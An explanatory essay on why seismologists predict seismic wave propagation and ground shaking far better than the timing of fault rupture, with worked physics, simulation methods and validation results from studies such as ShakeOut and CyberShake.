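# Why geophysics predicts seismic waves well and earthquakes poorly, and what this suggests about AI

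## Two prediction problems in one science

Seismology is the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth. Seismologists try to predict two things. The first, which can be called the shaking problem, is how the ground will move in a given place, such as a city, once a known stretch of fault has slipped. The second, the rupture problem, is when a fault will slip, where the slip will start and how far it will spread. Engineers use answers to the shaking problem to design buildings. Nobody has a reliable way to solve the rupture problem, and scientists have argued for more than half a century about whether one is possible.

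### How an earthquake happens

An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock suddenly slip past each other along a surface called a fault. The slip starts underground at the hypocentre, and the epicentre is the point on the Earth's surface directly above it, as Wald explains in *The Science of Earthquakes*, a primer from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Most damaging earthquakes happen less than 50 kilometres down, on faults that have broken before.

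The force behind earthquakes comes from tectonic plates, the slowly moving slabs that make up the Earth's outer shell. Plate edges are rough, and the weight of the rock above presses them together, so friction keeps a fault from slipping while the land on either side keeps moving. This bends the rock near the fault. Stress is the force per unit area inside the rock, and strain is the resulting deformation as a fraction of the rock's size, so squeezing a rock by 1 percent of its length is a strain of 0.01. Rock breaks when the stress on it passes a critical value, which Macmillan's textbook chapter *What Is an Earthquake?* calls its strength.

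The bending is very slight. *Strain accumulation and release mechanism of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake* (Thatcher, 1975) uses old survey measurements of a belt about 100 kilometres wide across the San Andreas Fault system. In the fifty years or so before the earthquake, the belt deformed by 0.4 to 0.9 parts per million a year. At that rate, each kilometre of ground is distorted by a few centimetres in fifty years.

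In 1906 the fault broke the surface along nearly 300 miles (about 480 kilometres), according to USGS. The two sides moved about 21 feet past each other near Olema, about 15 feet near Point Arena and about 9 feet south of San Francisco. Henry Fielding Reid, a geologist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the displaced ground and concluded that the rock had stored elastic stress and then sprung back, as a stretched rubber band does when someone cuts it. Geologists call this elastic rebound. USGS illustrates it with a straight fence built across the fault. As the plates move, the fence slowly bends into an S. After the earthquake both halves are straight again, but they no longer meet. The 1906 earthquake offset a real fence near Bolinas by about 8.5 feet.

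Slip on a fault begins on a small patch, where stress has overcome friction, and spreads at a mile or two per second, as Scientific American's *We May Never Predict Earthquakes, but We Can Make Them Less Deadly* describes. The moving rock sends out seismic waves. P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, arrive before S waves, which shake it from side to side. Surface waves stay near the top of the ground and usually cause the most intense shaking, according to EarthScope's *Seismology*. The delay between the P wave and the S wave grows with distance from the earthquake, so recordings from three stations are enough to locate an epicentre.

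The size of an earthquake is its magnitude. Seismologists first calculate the seismic moment, M₀, and then convert it to a moment magnitude, M_w. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* gives the two formulas:

M₀ = rigidity × area × slip

M_w = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

Rigidity is the stiffness of the rock against shearing, area is the area of fault that slipped, and slip is the average distance it moved. If a fault slips an average of 4.5 metres over a length of 300 kilometres and down to a depth of 16 kilometres, and the rock has a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, the moment is about 6.5 × 10²⁰ newton-metres and the magnitude is 7.8. Because of the factor of ⅔, each further unit of magnitude requires a moment 10^1.5, or about 32, times larger. The energy released rises by about the same factor, so both increase about 1,000-fold over two units. Intensity is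 the strength of shaking at a particular place, so it varies by location within an earthquake of a single magnitude.

### The shaking problem and the rupture problem

That calculation uses roughly the same fault as ShakeOut, a planning exercise that USGS and the California Geological Survey published in 2008. More than 300 scientists and engineers worked out what a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault would do. For the computer simulations of shaking, the modellers specified a slip that starts at Bombay Beach on the Salton Sea, runs 300 kilometres northwest to Lake Hughes, and offsets the two sides of the fault by 2 to 7 metres. They then calculated how the ground would move across southern California, down to features about 100 metres in size. USGS lists the results for 14 places. At Cajon Pass, which the fault crosses, the ground moves as much as 3.1 metres and reaches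 1.9 metres per second. The figures for Los Angeles are 0.7 metres and 0.6 metres per second, and for Woodland Hills 0.4 metres and 0.3 metres per second. The ground in Watts moves twice as fast as at the Los Angeles point.

In *The ShakeOut scenario*, Porter, Jones and colleagues (2011) used maps of this kind to estimate that the earthquake would cause 1,800 deaths, about 1,600 fires and $191 billion in losses.

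All of this depends on the slip. The modellers chose where the rupture would start, which way it would run and where it would stop, and different choices would have produced different shaking. USGS's *ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario Completed* calls an earthquake like this "inevitable" but gives no date. Eighteen years after the scenario came out, Craig (2026), in *When will the 'Big One' hit California?*, could follow the same rupture up the fault over 100 seconds, but could date its start only as "perhaps tomorrow, perhaps five years from now".

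Engineers need both halves, and they keep them apart. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of an international commission to the Italian government, describe how hazard maps combine two probabilities: the chance that a particular rupture happens in the period of interest, and the chance that it shakes a given site harder than some level if it does. In terms of yearly rates, the sum over every rupture that could affect the site is

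rate of shaking above x = Σ (rate of rupture i) × P(shaking above x, given rupture i)

The first factor covers the rupture problem, but only as an average rate or a probability, because nobody can give a date. The second factor is the shaking problem.

### What a physical prediction needs

Predicting how any object or material will move takes three ingredients.

The first is a conservation law, a rule that some quantity can be moved or converted but not created or destroyed. The important one for earthquakes is conservation of momentum. It means that the momentum of a piece of rock changes at a rate equal to the net force on it, which is Newton's second law.

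Conservation laws alone don't determine what will happen, because they hold for steel, water and granite alike. For a deforming material, conservation of mass and momentum supply four equations, but there are ten unknowns: the density, three components of velocity and six of stress. The second ingredient, a constitutive relation, supplies the missing equations by describing how the particular material responds to force. For rock under small loads, strain is proportional to stress. According to Brown University's *Constitutive Laws*, a set of notes on the mechanics of solids, such relations have to be measured because, apart from a few special cases, they cannot be calculated from first principles.

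The third ingredient is the state, meaning the values that one must know now for the equations to give the future.

The path of a thrown ball can be predicted well. The conservation law is conservation of momentum, and a force law takes the place of the constitutive relation. For a heavy ball, that force is almost entirely its weight. The state is the ball's position and velocity as it leaves the hand, and a camera can record both. A ball thrown at 20 metres per second and 45 degrees lands about 41 metres away on level ground, if air resistance is negligible. A small error in the state causes only a small error in the prediction. If the measured speed is wrong by 1 percent, the predicted landing point is wrong by about 2 percent, or 80 centimetres.

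Momentum is also conserved when someone slowly bends a dry stick until it breaks. The stick's stiffness is easy to measure, and one can use it to calculate the stick's curve as it bends. But the moment of the snap depends on the largest crack or the weakest knot, which may be inside the wood, and on how the crack grows once it starts, so two sticks that look alike break at different bends. Once a stick has snapped at a known place, one can again use stiffness and momentum to calculate the vibrations that run along the two halves.

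A stick bent until it snaps illustrates both earthquake prediction problems. Plate motion bends the rock, the slip of the fault is the snap, and seismic waves are the vibrations afterwards. To predict the waves, modellers take the slip as given and combine the constitutive relation, here the elasticity of rock, with conservation of momentum to get a wave equation. To predict the slip itself, they also need a law of friction for the fault and the stress and strength at each point of its surface, kilometres underground.

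### Prediction, forecast and early warning

Seismologists distinguish between predictions and forecasts, though the words mean the same thing in everyday speech. A prediction is an advance statement of the time, place and magnitude of an individual earthquake, each within stated narrow limits. It is either right or wrong. Jordan and colleagues call a failed prediction a "false alarm" and an unpredicted earthquake a "failure to predict". A forecast is the probability that earthquakes of a given size will occur in a given region and period.

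USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* requires the same three elements of a prediction. Without a time, a claim can never be proved wrong. Someone who says that a magnitude 8 earthquake will strike the Pacific Northwest is almost certainly right, even if centuries pass without one. A claim that leaves out the place or the magnitude can be wrong but hardly ever is. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example of an earthquake "tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which is almost certain to happen somewhere in the world.

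A prediction that names no place can easily come true by chance, even if it specifies a large magnitude. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen each year worldwide, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction*. If they occur at random, someone with no special knowledge who predicts at least one somewhere in the world in the next 30 days will be right about 75 percent of the time. A successful prediction counts as evidence only if it was unlikely to come true by chance, so it must specify time, place and magnitude, each within narrow limits.

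By this standard, USGS says, "Neither the USGS nor any other scientists have ever predicted a major earthquake." It does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. The closest case it mentions happened in China several decades ago, when small earthquakes and odd animal behaviour led many people to sleep outdoors before a destructive earthquake. USGS counts this as a forecast rather than a prediction. Such small earthquakes seldom lead to a large one, and China's next large earthquake came without any of these signs and killed thousands.

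USGS does publish forecasts. Its *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives the Los Angeles region a 60 percent chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake within 30 years, and a 31 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5. USGS uses "forecast" mainly for aftershocks and calls these longer-range figures "probabilities", but Jordan and colleagues call both forecasts, which is simpler. Thirty years without a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would not refute the 31 percent figure. One can test forecasts only in bulk, by checking whether events given a 31 percent chance happen about 31 percent of the time.

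Earthquake early warning predicts the shaking from an earthquake that has already begun, not the earthquake itself. Seismometers near the hypocentre detect the first waves, computers quickly estimate the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out at close to the speed of light, while the damaging waves travel at a few kilometres per second. The ShakeAlert system does this in California, Oregon and Washington. For an earthquake off the Washington coast, Seattle or Portland might get tens of seconds of warning.

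The L'Aquila earthquake in central Italy, which led to the commission's report, shows how much a prediction and a forecast can differ. A 2004 hazard map had marked the area as one of the most dangerous in the country. In early 2009, during a run of small earthquakes, a local laboratory technician named Giuliani issued predictions that media reports linked to measurements of radon gas. At least two were false alarms. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people, and the commission found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of it. From the next morning Italy's national geophysics institute produced 24-hour aftershock forecasts, and statistical tests later showed that these followed the sequence well. The long-range forecast had identified the right region, and the short-range forecasts worked after the main earthquake, but nobody had predicted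 its date.

Seismologists disagree about whether anyone will ever be able to predict large earthquakes. Some think a large earthquake grows out of a chain of tiny effects so sensitive that prediction will always be impossible. Others think a predictive signal exists but nobody has measured it yet. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, trace this disagreement back through a seven-week debate in *Nature* in 1999. They also cite the seismologist Thomas Jordan's 2006 distinction between limits that come from the physics of faults and those that come from incomplete models or data. A long run of failed predictions doesn't show which kind of limit is responsible.

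The stick example suggests that earthquakes are hard to predict because of the third ingredient, the state, since nobody can see the flaw inside the wood. This is still a guess. Even if instruments could reach the whole fault, a poor law of friction would spoil predictions, and so would a process that magnifies small errors. Conservation of momentum holds for both the slip and the waves, in the same rock and within the same few minutes, so it can't explain why the waves are easier to predict.

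## How seismic waves are calculated

Seismologists calculate seismic waves with elastodynamics, the theory of motion in elastic solids. It combines conservation of momentum with Hooke's law (strain is proportional to stress) to give an equation for how a disturbance spreads through rock. Seismologists can measure the rock properties in this equation from the surface.

### From momentum to a wave equation

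The equation comes from applying Newton's second law to a small cube of rock. The surrounding rock pushes and pulls on the cube's six faces, and the force on each face is the stress there times the area of the face. If the stress is the same on two opposite faces, the forces cancel, however large they are. The cube accelerates only if the stress changes from one side to the other. Adding up these differences over the three pairs of faces and dividing by the cube's volume gives the divergence of the stress, written ∇·σ. Newton's law then becomes

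ρ ∂²u/∂t² = ∇·σ + f

where ρ is density, u is the displacement of the rock from its position before the earthquake, t is time, σ is stress and f is any other force per unit volume. In words, density times acceleration equals the divergence of stress plus the body force. This is Cauchy's momentum equation, which *Analytic and numerical solutions to the seismic wave equation in continuous media* (2020) equates with Newton's second law.

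Hooke's law makes the equation specific to rock. For rock that is equally stiff in all directions, the law is

σ_ij = λ δ_ij (ε₁₁ + ε₂₂ + ε₃₃) + 2μ ε_ij

The indices i and j stand for the three directions in space, ε is strain, and δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 if they differ. The two elastic moduli, λ and μ, describe the rock's stiffness. μ is the rigidity that appears in the formula for seismic moment, and λ adds resistance to changes of volume. Strain is just the rate at which displacement varies from place to place, so substituting Hooke's law into the momentum equation leaves displacement as the only unknown. In uniform rock the result is

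ρ ∂²u/∂t² = (λ + μ) ∇(∇·u) + μ ∇²u + f

Hooke's law works only for small strains. The strain in a passing wave is roughly the speed of the ground divided by the speed of the wave. In the ShakeOut scenario, the ground in Los Angeles moves at up to 0.6 metres per second. In hard rock, where S waves travel at about 3,300 metres per second, that motion would cause a strain of about 0.02 percent, which is small enough for Hooke's law to hold. In soft soil, where S waves may travel at only 250 metres per second, the same motion would cause a strain of 0.24 percent, and stress would no longer be proportional to strain. *Large-Scale 3D Ground-Motion Synthesis with Physics-Inspired Latent Operator Flow Matching* (Shi, Lavrentiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of thousands of earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Area and lists the omission of this soil behaviour as a limitation.

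The last input is the initial state of the rock. *Review and Recent Developments on the Perfectly Matched Layer (PML) Method* (2021) sets out that the equation needs the rock's displacement and velocity everywhere at time zero. For an earthquake, both are zero because the ground starts out still.

Rock is already under heavy stress when an earthquake starts. But the forces on it were in balance before then, and u measures only the change since, so the earlier stress cancels out of the equation to a very good approximation. A modeller can therefore calculate the waves, though not the slip, without knowing this stress.

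### How fast the waves travel

The wave speeds follow from the simplest case, in which the rock moves only along the x direction and its motion varies only along x. This is a P wave. Hooke's law reduces to σ = (λ + 2μ) ∂u/∂x, and without body forces the momentum equation becomes

∂²u/∂t² = [(λ + 2μ)/ρ] ∂²u/∂x²

A pulse of any shape g, moving at a speed α, has the form u = g(t − x/α). Differentiating it twice with respect to time gives g″, and differentiating it twice with respect to distance gives g″/α². The pulse therefore satisfies the equation if α² = (λ + 2μ)/ρ. In an S wave the rock moves sideways, the stress is μ ∂u/∂x, and the same argument gives a speed β. The two speeds are

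α = √((λ + 2μ)/ρ)

β = √(μ/ρ)

Reasonable values for hard rock in the crust are 30 billion pascals (30 GPa) for both moduli and 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre for the density. With these values, P waves travel at about 5.8 kilometres per second and S waves at about 3.3. At a station 100 kilometres away, the P wave arrives after about 17 seconds and the S wave after about 30.

P waves are faster than S waves in any ordinary rock, since λ + 2μ is larger than μ. A liquid has no rigidity, so μ is zero and S waves cannot cross it. EarthScope gives the Earth's liquid outer core as an example.

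If the assumed speed of the S wave is wrong by 1 percent, its predicted arrival time is wrong by 0.3 seconds. If the stiffness μ is wrong by 1 percent, the arrival time is wrong by only 0.15 seconds, because the speed depends on the square root of μ and is therefore wrong by half a percent.

### Adding small sources together

The wave equation is linear, meaning that displacement appears only to the first power. If one force produces a motion u₁ and a second produces u₂, the two together produce u₁ + u₂. Doubling a force doubles the motion. *Reduced-order modeling for complex 3D seismic wave propagation* (Rekoske, May and Gabriel, 2024) uses equations that also account for the energy rock turns into heat, and these equations are still linear.

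This lets a modeller break a complicated source into tiny impulses, calculate the effect of each and add the results. The ground motion at one place caused by a unit impulse at another is called a Green's function. G_ij(x, t; ξ) is the displacement in direction i at place x, a time t after a unit impulse in direction j at place ξ. The displacement from any set of forces is then

u_i(x, t) = Σ_j ∫∫ G_ij(x, t − τ; ξ) f_j(ξ, τ) dτ dV

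The integrals add up the forces at every place ξ and every earlier time τ.

A Green's function depends on the rock and not on the earthquake, so seismologists can use the same one for every earthquake that starts at the same place. Sometimes they don't need a model of the rock. Rekoske and colleagues describe how a recording of a small earthquake can serve as an empirical Green's function for a larger one if the two are close together and slip in a similar way. This works because waves from both pass through the same rock on their way to the instrument.

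### How slip on a fault becomes a source

AI4EPS's *Earthquake Source and Seismic Wave*, a set of university lecture notes, models an earthquake as slip across a surface inside elastic rock. To use Green's functions, a modeller replaces this slip with forces that would produce the same waves. Nothing outside the Earth pushes on it during an earthquake, so its total momentum and angular momentum stay the same. The forces must therefore cancel, and so must their turning effects. Two pairs of opposing forces can satisfy both conditions. Seismologists call this arrangement a double couple, and its strength is the seismic moment.

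For a small fault in uniform rock, the calculation fits on one line. Far from the fault, and in the direction where S waves are strongest, the displacement at distance r is

u = (moment released per second) / (4πρβ³r)

A magnitude 6 earthquake has a moment of about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ newton-metres. If it releases this moment evenly over 5 seconds, the S wave displaces rock 100 kilometres away by about 2 millimetres. The formula for P waves has α in place of β, so the largest P-wave displacement is about one-fifth of that. Real ground motion differs from these estimates because waves reflect at the surface and grow in soft sediment.

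A large fault is too long to treat as a point. Modellers divide it into patches and add up their effects:

motion at the site = Σ M_k g_k(t − t_k)

M_k is the moment of patch k, t_k is the time the rupture reaches it, and g_k is the motion at the site from a unit of moment released at that patch. If a patch slips gradually, its contribution is a sum over time.

Adding up the waves from each patch explains why shaking depends on the direction of the rupture. Ruptures usually travel a little more slowly than S waves. Suppose one runs along 300 kilometres of fault at 2.8 kilometres per second, which takes 107 seconds. Just beyond the far end, the S wave from the first patch arrives after 90 seconds and the S wave from the last patch after 107, so the S waves from the whole fault arrive within 17 seconds of each other. At the starting end, they arrive over 197 seconds. The same slip therefore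 produces a short, strong burst at the far end and longer, weaker shaking at the starting end.

*Ground-motion simulation of multi-segment ruptures on the Alpine-Marlborough fault system* (Bradley, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in simulated New Zealand earthquakes of about magnitude 8.3. Each rupture started near the southern end of the Alpine Fault and ran north for 295 to 395 seconds. At the same distance from the fault, the ground generally moved faster at sites further north.

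As in ShakeOut, the modellers chose the slip and its timing. To calculate them instead, they would have had to add a law of friction to the wave equation as a boundary condition on the fault.

### Why small errors stay small

Suppose a modeller runs two calculations with slightly different slip. Because the equation is linear, the difference between the two results also obeys it, with the difference in slip as its source. Overestimating the slip by 5 percent everywhere makes the predicted motion 5 percent too large everywhere, and starting the whole rupture one second late delays the predicted shaking by one second.

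Errors can't grow by themselves either. Multiplying the momentum equation by velocity and adding up over the whole body of rock gives an equation for energy, which is the sum of two parts:

E = ½ ∫ ρ |∂u/∂t|² dV + ½ ∫ σ:ε dV

The first is the energy of motion and the second is the energy stored in the strained rock. *Elastic wave propagation in anisotropic solids using energy-stable finite differences* (2020) shows that E stays constant if no outside force acts and the boundary is fixed or free. The difference between two calculations obeys the same equation, so its energy also stays constant once the sources have stopped. In real rock, this energy falls because friction turns it into heat.

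By contrast, the tilt of a pencil balanced on its point doubles at short, regular intervals, so even a very small error in the starting tilt soon ruins a prediction of how it falls.

The energy argument limits the total error but not the error at each place. Waves can focus, and a sedimentary basin can trap them, so the error may be larger in one neighbourhood than in the next.

The motion doesn't depend linearly on the rock's stiffness. An error in stiffness has the same effect as an extra source spread through the rock, with a strength proportional to the error and to the strain of the passing wave. The resulting error grows steadily along the wave's path. If the speeds are wrong by 1 percent, the S wave's predicted arrival is off by 0.3 seconds after 100 kilometres and 3 seconds after 1,000.

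How much a timing error matters depends on the wave's period, the time it takes to complete one cycle. For a wave with a 10-second period, an error of 0.3 seconds is 3 percent of a cycle, and the predicted seismogram still looks right. For a wave with a 0.6-second period, the same error is half a cycle, so the calculation predicts a peak where the instrument records a trough, although the overall strength of the shaking may still be about right. Predicting each peak of a fast vibration therefore requires much better knowledge of the rock than predicting each peak of a slow one.

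### How earthquakes measure the rock

Seismologists use recordings of earlier earthquakes to work out how fast waves travel through different parts of the Earth. To get a wave's total travel time, they divide the length of each stretch of its path by the wave speed there, then add up the results. With travel times from enough crossing paths, they can reverse this calculation to find the speeds. This method, called seismic tomography, is similar to how a CT scanner builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles.

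Suppose that two blocks of rock have unknown speeds. One S wave crosses 60 kilometres of the first block and 40 of the second in 32 seconds. Another crosses 20 kilometres of the first and 80 of the second in 34 seconds. If a and b are the times needed to cross one kilometre of each block,

60a + 40b = 32

20a + 80b = 34

The solution is a = 0.30 and b = 0.35 seconds per kilometre, so the speeds are about 3.3 and 2.9 kilometres per second. Real problems have many more unknowns, and the times contain errors. Seismologists also have to estimate the earthquakes' locations and starting times. Explosions help, because the people who set them off know exactly where and when they happened.

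Nolet, Bonnieux and colleagues (2026), in *A New Global P-wave Tomographic Model of the Earth's Mantle*, used 10,571,152 arrival times to map P-wave speeds in the mantle, the layer of rock between the crust and the core. The arrival times differed from a simpler model's predictions by an average of 2.14 times the expected measurement error. They differed from the new model's predictions by 0.99 times, about what measurement error alone would produce. The map shows features about 300 kilometres across in the upper mantle under continents with many instruments. It is poorer under much of the oceans because few instruments there record the waves.

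Arrival times are only a small part of a seismogram, and full-waveform inversion uses the rest. In this method, seismologists simulate an earthquake with a trial model of the rock, compare the simulated seismograms with the real ones, adjust the model to reduce the differences, and repeat. To find out which adjustments would help, they run a second simulation for each earthquake, in which the differences are sent back from the stations into the rock.

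Schiller, Keating and colleagues (2026) did this 310 times in *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia*, using data from 163 earthquakes and 7,431 stations. They began with waves with a 50-second period and worked down to 18 seconds. The order matters because if a simulated wave is more than half a cycle off from the recorded one, the procedure may match it to the wrong peak and make the model worse. Longer-period waves tolerate larger errors in speed, so they can correct the model enough for shorter-period ones to be useful.

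Schiller and colleagues set aside 17 other earthquakes to check that the model did not fit only the data used to build it. They stopped at a period of 18 seconds because their simulations could not match surface waves at shorter periods. They attributed this to having too few recordings rather than too little computing power.

Seismologists disagree about whether full-waveform inversion is the better method. Nolet and colleagues report that their approach is at least a thousand times faster than recent full-waveform inversions, with comparable resolution for P waves and a better fit to arrival times.

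Either kind of map is useful only if the rock changes little from one earthquake to the next. In 2002, seismologists set off explosions at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault. They repeated them at the same places three months after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake there in September 2004. According to *Seismic evidence for rock damage and healing on the San Andreas fault* (2006), waves had slowed by 1.0 to 1.5 percent in a zone about 200 metres wide along the fault, and by less elsewhere. That would delay an S wave crossing the zone at 3.3 kilometres per second by about a thousandth of a second.

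The 2003 San Simeon earthquake slowed S waves near Parkfield by only about 0.02 percent, according to *Constraining depth range of S wave velocity decrease after large earthquakes*. That would delay a wave by 0.006 seconds over a 30-second journey. In *Postseismic Relaxation Along the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield*, Brenguier, Campillo and colleagues used the faint background vibration of the ground to measure the changes after both this earthquake and the Parkfield earthquake. The slowing after the Parkfield earthquake faded over several years. Such changes are much smaller than the errors in most maps of wave speed.

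The speed of a seismic wave depends on the rock's ratios of stiffness to density. Seismologists can use recordings of one earthquake to measure these ratios, which also determine how waves from later earthquakes will travel. The recordings reveal much less about the total stress on a fault, because that stress hardly affects the waves.

### Solving the equation by computer

The wave equation has exact solutions for uniform rock, but modellers have to solve it numerically for a real region with mountains, basins and layers of different stiffness.

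In the finite-difference method, they cover the region with a grid of points and replace each derivative with a difference between neighbouring values. For a wave moving at speed c in one dimension, with grid spacing Δx and time step Δt, the rule is

u(x, t + Δt) = 2u(x, t) − u(x, t − Δt) + (cΔt/Δx)² [u(x + Δx, t) − 2u(x, t) + u(x − Δx, t)]

The right-hand side uses only the present and previous values at a point and the present values at its neighbours. The computer applies the rule at every point, moves forward one time step and repeats. Each step has to be short enough that the wave crosses at most one grid spacing, or small numerical errors grow until they dominate the solution.

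The grid also has to be fine enough to represent the shortest wave. Bradley and colleagues calculated waves of up to 1 hertz, or one cycle per second, with a minimum S-wave speed of 500 metres per second. The shortest wavelength was therefore 500 metres, and their grid spacing of 100 metres gave five points per wavelength. Shi and colleagues wanted eight points per wavelength and allowed S-wave speeds down to 250 metres per second, so their spacing was 31.25 metres.

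The spectral-element method divides the rock into blocks and describes the motion within each one by a polynomial, a smooth curve, instead of single values at grid points. The blocks can be shaped to fit hills and the boundaries between layers. According to the *Waves 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026), this has become the usual method over the past 15 years for waves that travel a long way through the Earth, because it is accurate for surface waves and requires a manageable amount of computation. SPECFEM is a widely used family of programs that use this method. A model of one region has artificial edges, which must absorb waves to suppress false reflections. *Seismology modeling agent* (2025) describes the absorbing layers that one of the SPECFEM programs uses for this.

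Shorter waves quickly become expensive. Halving the shortest wavelength requires twice as many grid points in each of three directions, or eight times as many in all. The time step also has to be half as long, so there are twice as many steps. The total work is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

times as much. Anders Petersson, who develops wave simulation software, uses the same factor in the Exascale Computing Project's *EQSIM and RAJA*, and estimates that reaching 10 hertz is about 1,000 times harder than reaching 1 or 2. Some methods do better by exploiting the smoothness of waves around the source. The documentation for one of them, AxiSEM3D's *Cost and resolution*, gives a factor of 8 for each doubling of frequency.

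Better software and the Frontier supercomputer have raised the maximum frequency in simulations of earthquakes on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, from 2 or 3 hertz to between 8 and 10, according to the Computational Infrastructure for Geodynamics (2023). By the fourth-power rule, reaching the higher frequencies takes between 50 and 600 times as much computation.

The numerical methods contribute little error if the grid is fine enough. Breuer and Heinecke (2022), in *Next-Generation Local Time Stepping for the ADER-DG Finite Element Method*, simulated the magnitude 5.1 La Habra earthquake of 2014, in southern California, at frequencies up to 5 hertz. The run divided the rock into 2.1 billion pieces and took 48 hours on 1,536 nodes of a supercomputer. Another team had simulated the earthquake with a finite-difference program, using the same description of the rock and the slip. The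 two programs produced almost identical seismograms at the three stations compared. If such a calculation fails to match a real seismogram, the likelier causes are errors in the map of the rock, in the assumed slip or in the assumption that the ground obeys Hooke's law.

Modellers can also run slow simulations once and reuse the results. Rekoske and colleagues simulated six elementary sources at each of 500 places beneath the Los Angeles area. Six are enough because any point source is a weighted sum of them. Each of the 3,000 runs took about 192 processor-hours. They used the results to build an approximate model that produces a new set of seismograms in 0.001 processor-hours, with an average error below 0.01 centimetres per second. Shi and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated earthquakes, and it generated 5,300 of them in 0.386 hours on a single graphics processor. The original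 simulations had taken about 4,000 hours on graphics processors and 6,200 hours on ordinary ones.

These shortcuts can't be more accurate than the simulations behind them, which depend on the map of the rock. Such maps are improving. The map behind Bradley and colleagues' 2017 simulations modelled only one sedimentary basin in detail, while their newer map of New Zealand includes 45. But Shi and colleagues point out that waves above 3 to 5 hertz depend on soil that varies over tens of metres, and few places have measurements that detailed. Above 1 hertz, Bradley and colleagues switch to a simpler method, which treats the source as partly random and the rock as a stack of flat layers.

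## How accurately ground shaking is predicted

Seismologists can predict when a wave will arrive much more accurately than how hard it will shake the ground. Predicted arrival times are usually right to within a second or two, even over thousands of kilometres. Predictions of shaking strength are often wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

### Arrival times

The usual reference for arrival times is ak135, a 1995 model of the Earth in which wave speed depends only on depth. Waves therefore travel at the same speed 100 kilometres under the Himalayas as 100 kilometres under the Pacific. In this model, a P wave from a shallow earthquake takes about ten minutes to reach a station 60 degrees away around the globe, or about 6,700 kilometres.

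Nolet and colleagues list 7.3 million differences between the arrival times of real P waves and those predicted by ak135, each averaged over a bundle of similar paths. These delays have a standard deviation of 1.06 seconds, which is less than 0.2 percent of a ten-minute journey. Part of this spread is measurement error, because the exact start of a wave is hard to read on a seismogram. The average measurement error is about 0.75 seconds. If it is independent of the errors in ak135, those errors also amount to about 0.75 seconds, because √(1.06² − 0.75²) ≈ 0.75.

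Three-dimensional maps of wave speed can reduce the error further. With the new map by Nolet and colleagues, the average error for these P waves is 0.7 seconds, but they fitted the map to the same arrival times. They also tested two maps that other teams had made from different data by full-waveform inversion, and the average errors were 1.1 and 1.0 seconds. These errors are no better than that of ak135, whose standard deviation corresponds to an average error of about 0.85 seconds. The two maps were more accurate than ak135 on the full set of arrivals, which includes waves that passed through the core.

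All these figures make the models look slightly more accurate than they are, because seismologists estimate where and when most earthquakes started from the same wave arrivals, and this absorbs some of the error. To test the two other maps fairly, Nolet and colleagues shifted the earthquakes' starting times by about a second and their positions by about 20 kilometres in each direction.

### Simulations of real earthquakes

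Modellers test predictions of ground shaking by simulating a past earthquake and comparing the result with recordings. *0–5 Hz deterministic 3-D ground motion simulations for the 2014 La Habra* (Hu, Olsen and Day, 2022) does this for the magnitude 5.1 La Habra earthquake. Different simulation programs produce closely matching results for this earthquake, so mismatches with the recordings must come mainly from the inputs.

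Hu and colleagues ran 17 simulations with different assumptions about hills, shallow rock and how quickly the ground absorbs waves. They compared them with recordings from 259 stations on seven measures, including peak velocity, duration and energy. If the simulated value of a measure is x and the recorded value is y, its score is

score = 10 erfc(2|x − y| / (x + y))

The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as its argument grows, so a perfect match scores 10. Hu and colleagues count a score above 4.5 as fair and one above 6.5 as very good. Their simulations averaged 5.1 to 5.4 between 0.15 and 2.5 hertz, and 4.0 to 4.8 between 2.5 and 5 hertz. If every measure were wrong by the same factor, that factor would be 1.55 for a score of 5.4 and 1.85 for a score of 4.0.

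The modellers used information that they would not have before an earthquake. They started with 40 versions of the slip, all with the same magnitude and fault orientation, and kept the one that best matched the recordings. They also chose La Habra partly because it was small enough for Hooke's law to apply to the ground. The scores therefore measure how well the wave calculation works for moderate shaking when the slip is roughly known.

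CyberShake, a programme run by the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC), uses similar simulations to estimate earthquake hazard. In *CyberShake Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Model for Northern California*, Callaghan, Meng and colleagues (2026) extended it to 315 sites around San Francisco Bay, with hundreds of thousands of seismograms for each site. Modellers can compute this many because of reciprocity, which means that a push at A moves the ground at B exactly as much as the same push at B moves the ground at A. They can therefore simulate a push at the site, calculate the motion on every nearby fault, and reuse the result for every earthquake.

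*Validation for CyberShake in Northern California* (2026), a conference presentation, describes 64 simulations of the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 at about 40 stations that had recorded it. All 64 used the same fault area, hypocentre and magnitude, but each had a different pattern of slip. The aim was to check that the real shaking fell within the range of the simulations, rather than to reproduce it exactly. The simulations had less bias than either statistical models of past shaking or simulations that treat the rock as flat layers. Bias is the average error, so a model with little bias can still be badly wrong at individual stations.

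### Why high frequencies are harder

According to Hu and colleagues, simulations up to about 1 hertz are now routine and generally fit recordings satisfactorily. The fit gets worse at higher frequencies. SCEC's *CyberShake Study 24.8*, which covers northern California, solves the wave equation only up to 1 hertz and adds a partly random signal from 1 to 50 hertz.

By a common rule of thumb, a building sways with a period of about a tenth of a second per storey. A ten-storey building therefore responds most to waves of about 1 hertz, and a two-storey house to waves of about 5 hertz. The simulations are most reliable for tall buildings and long bridges, and least reliable for ordinary houses.

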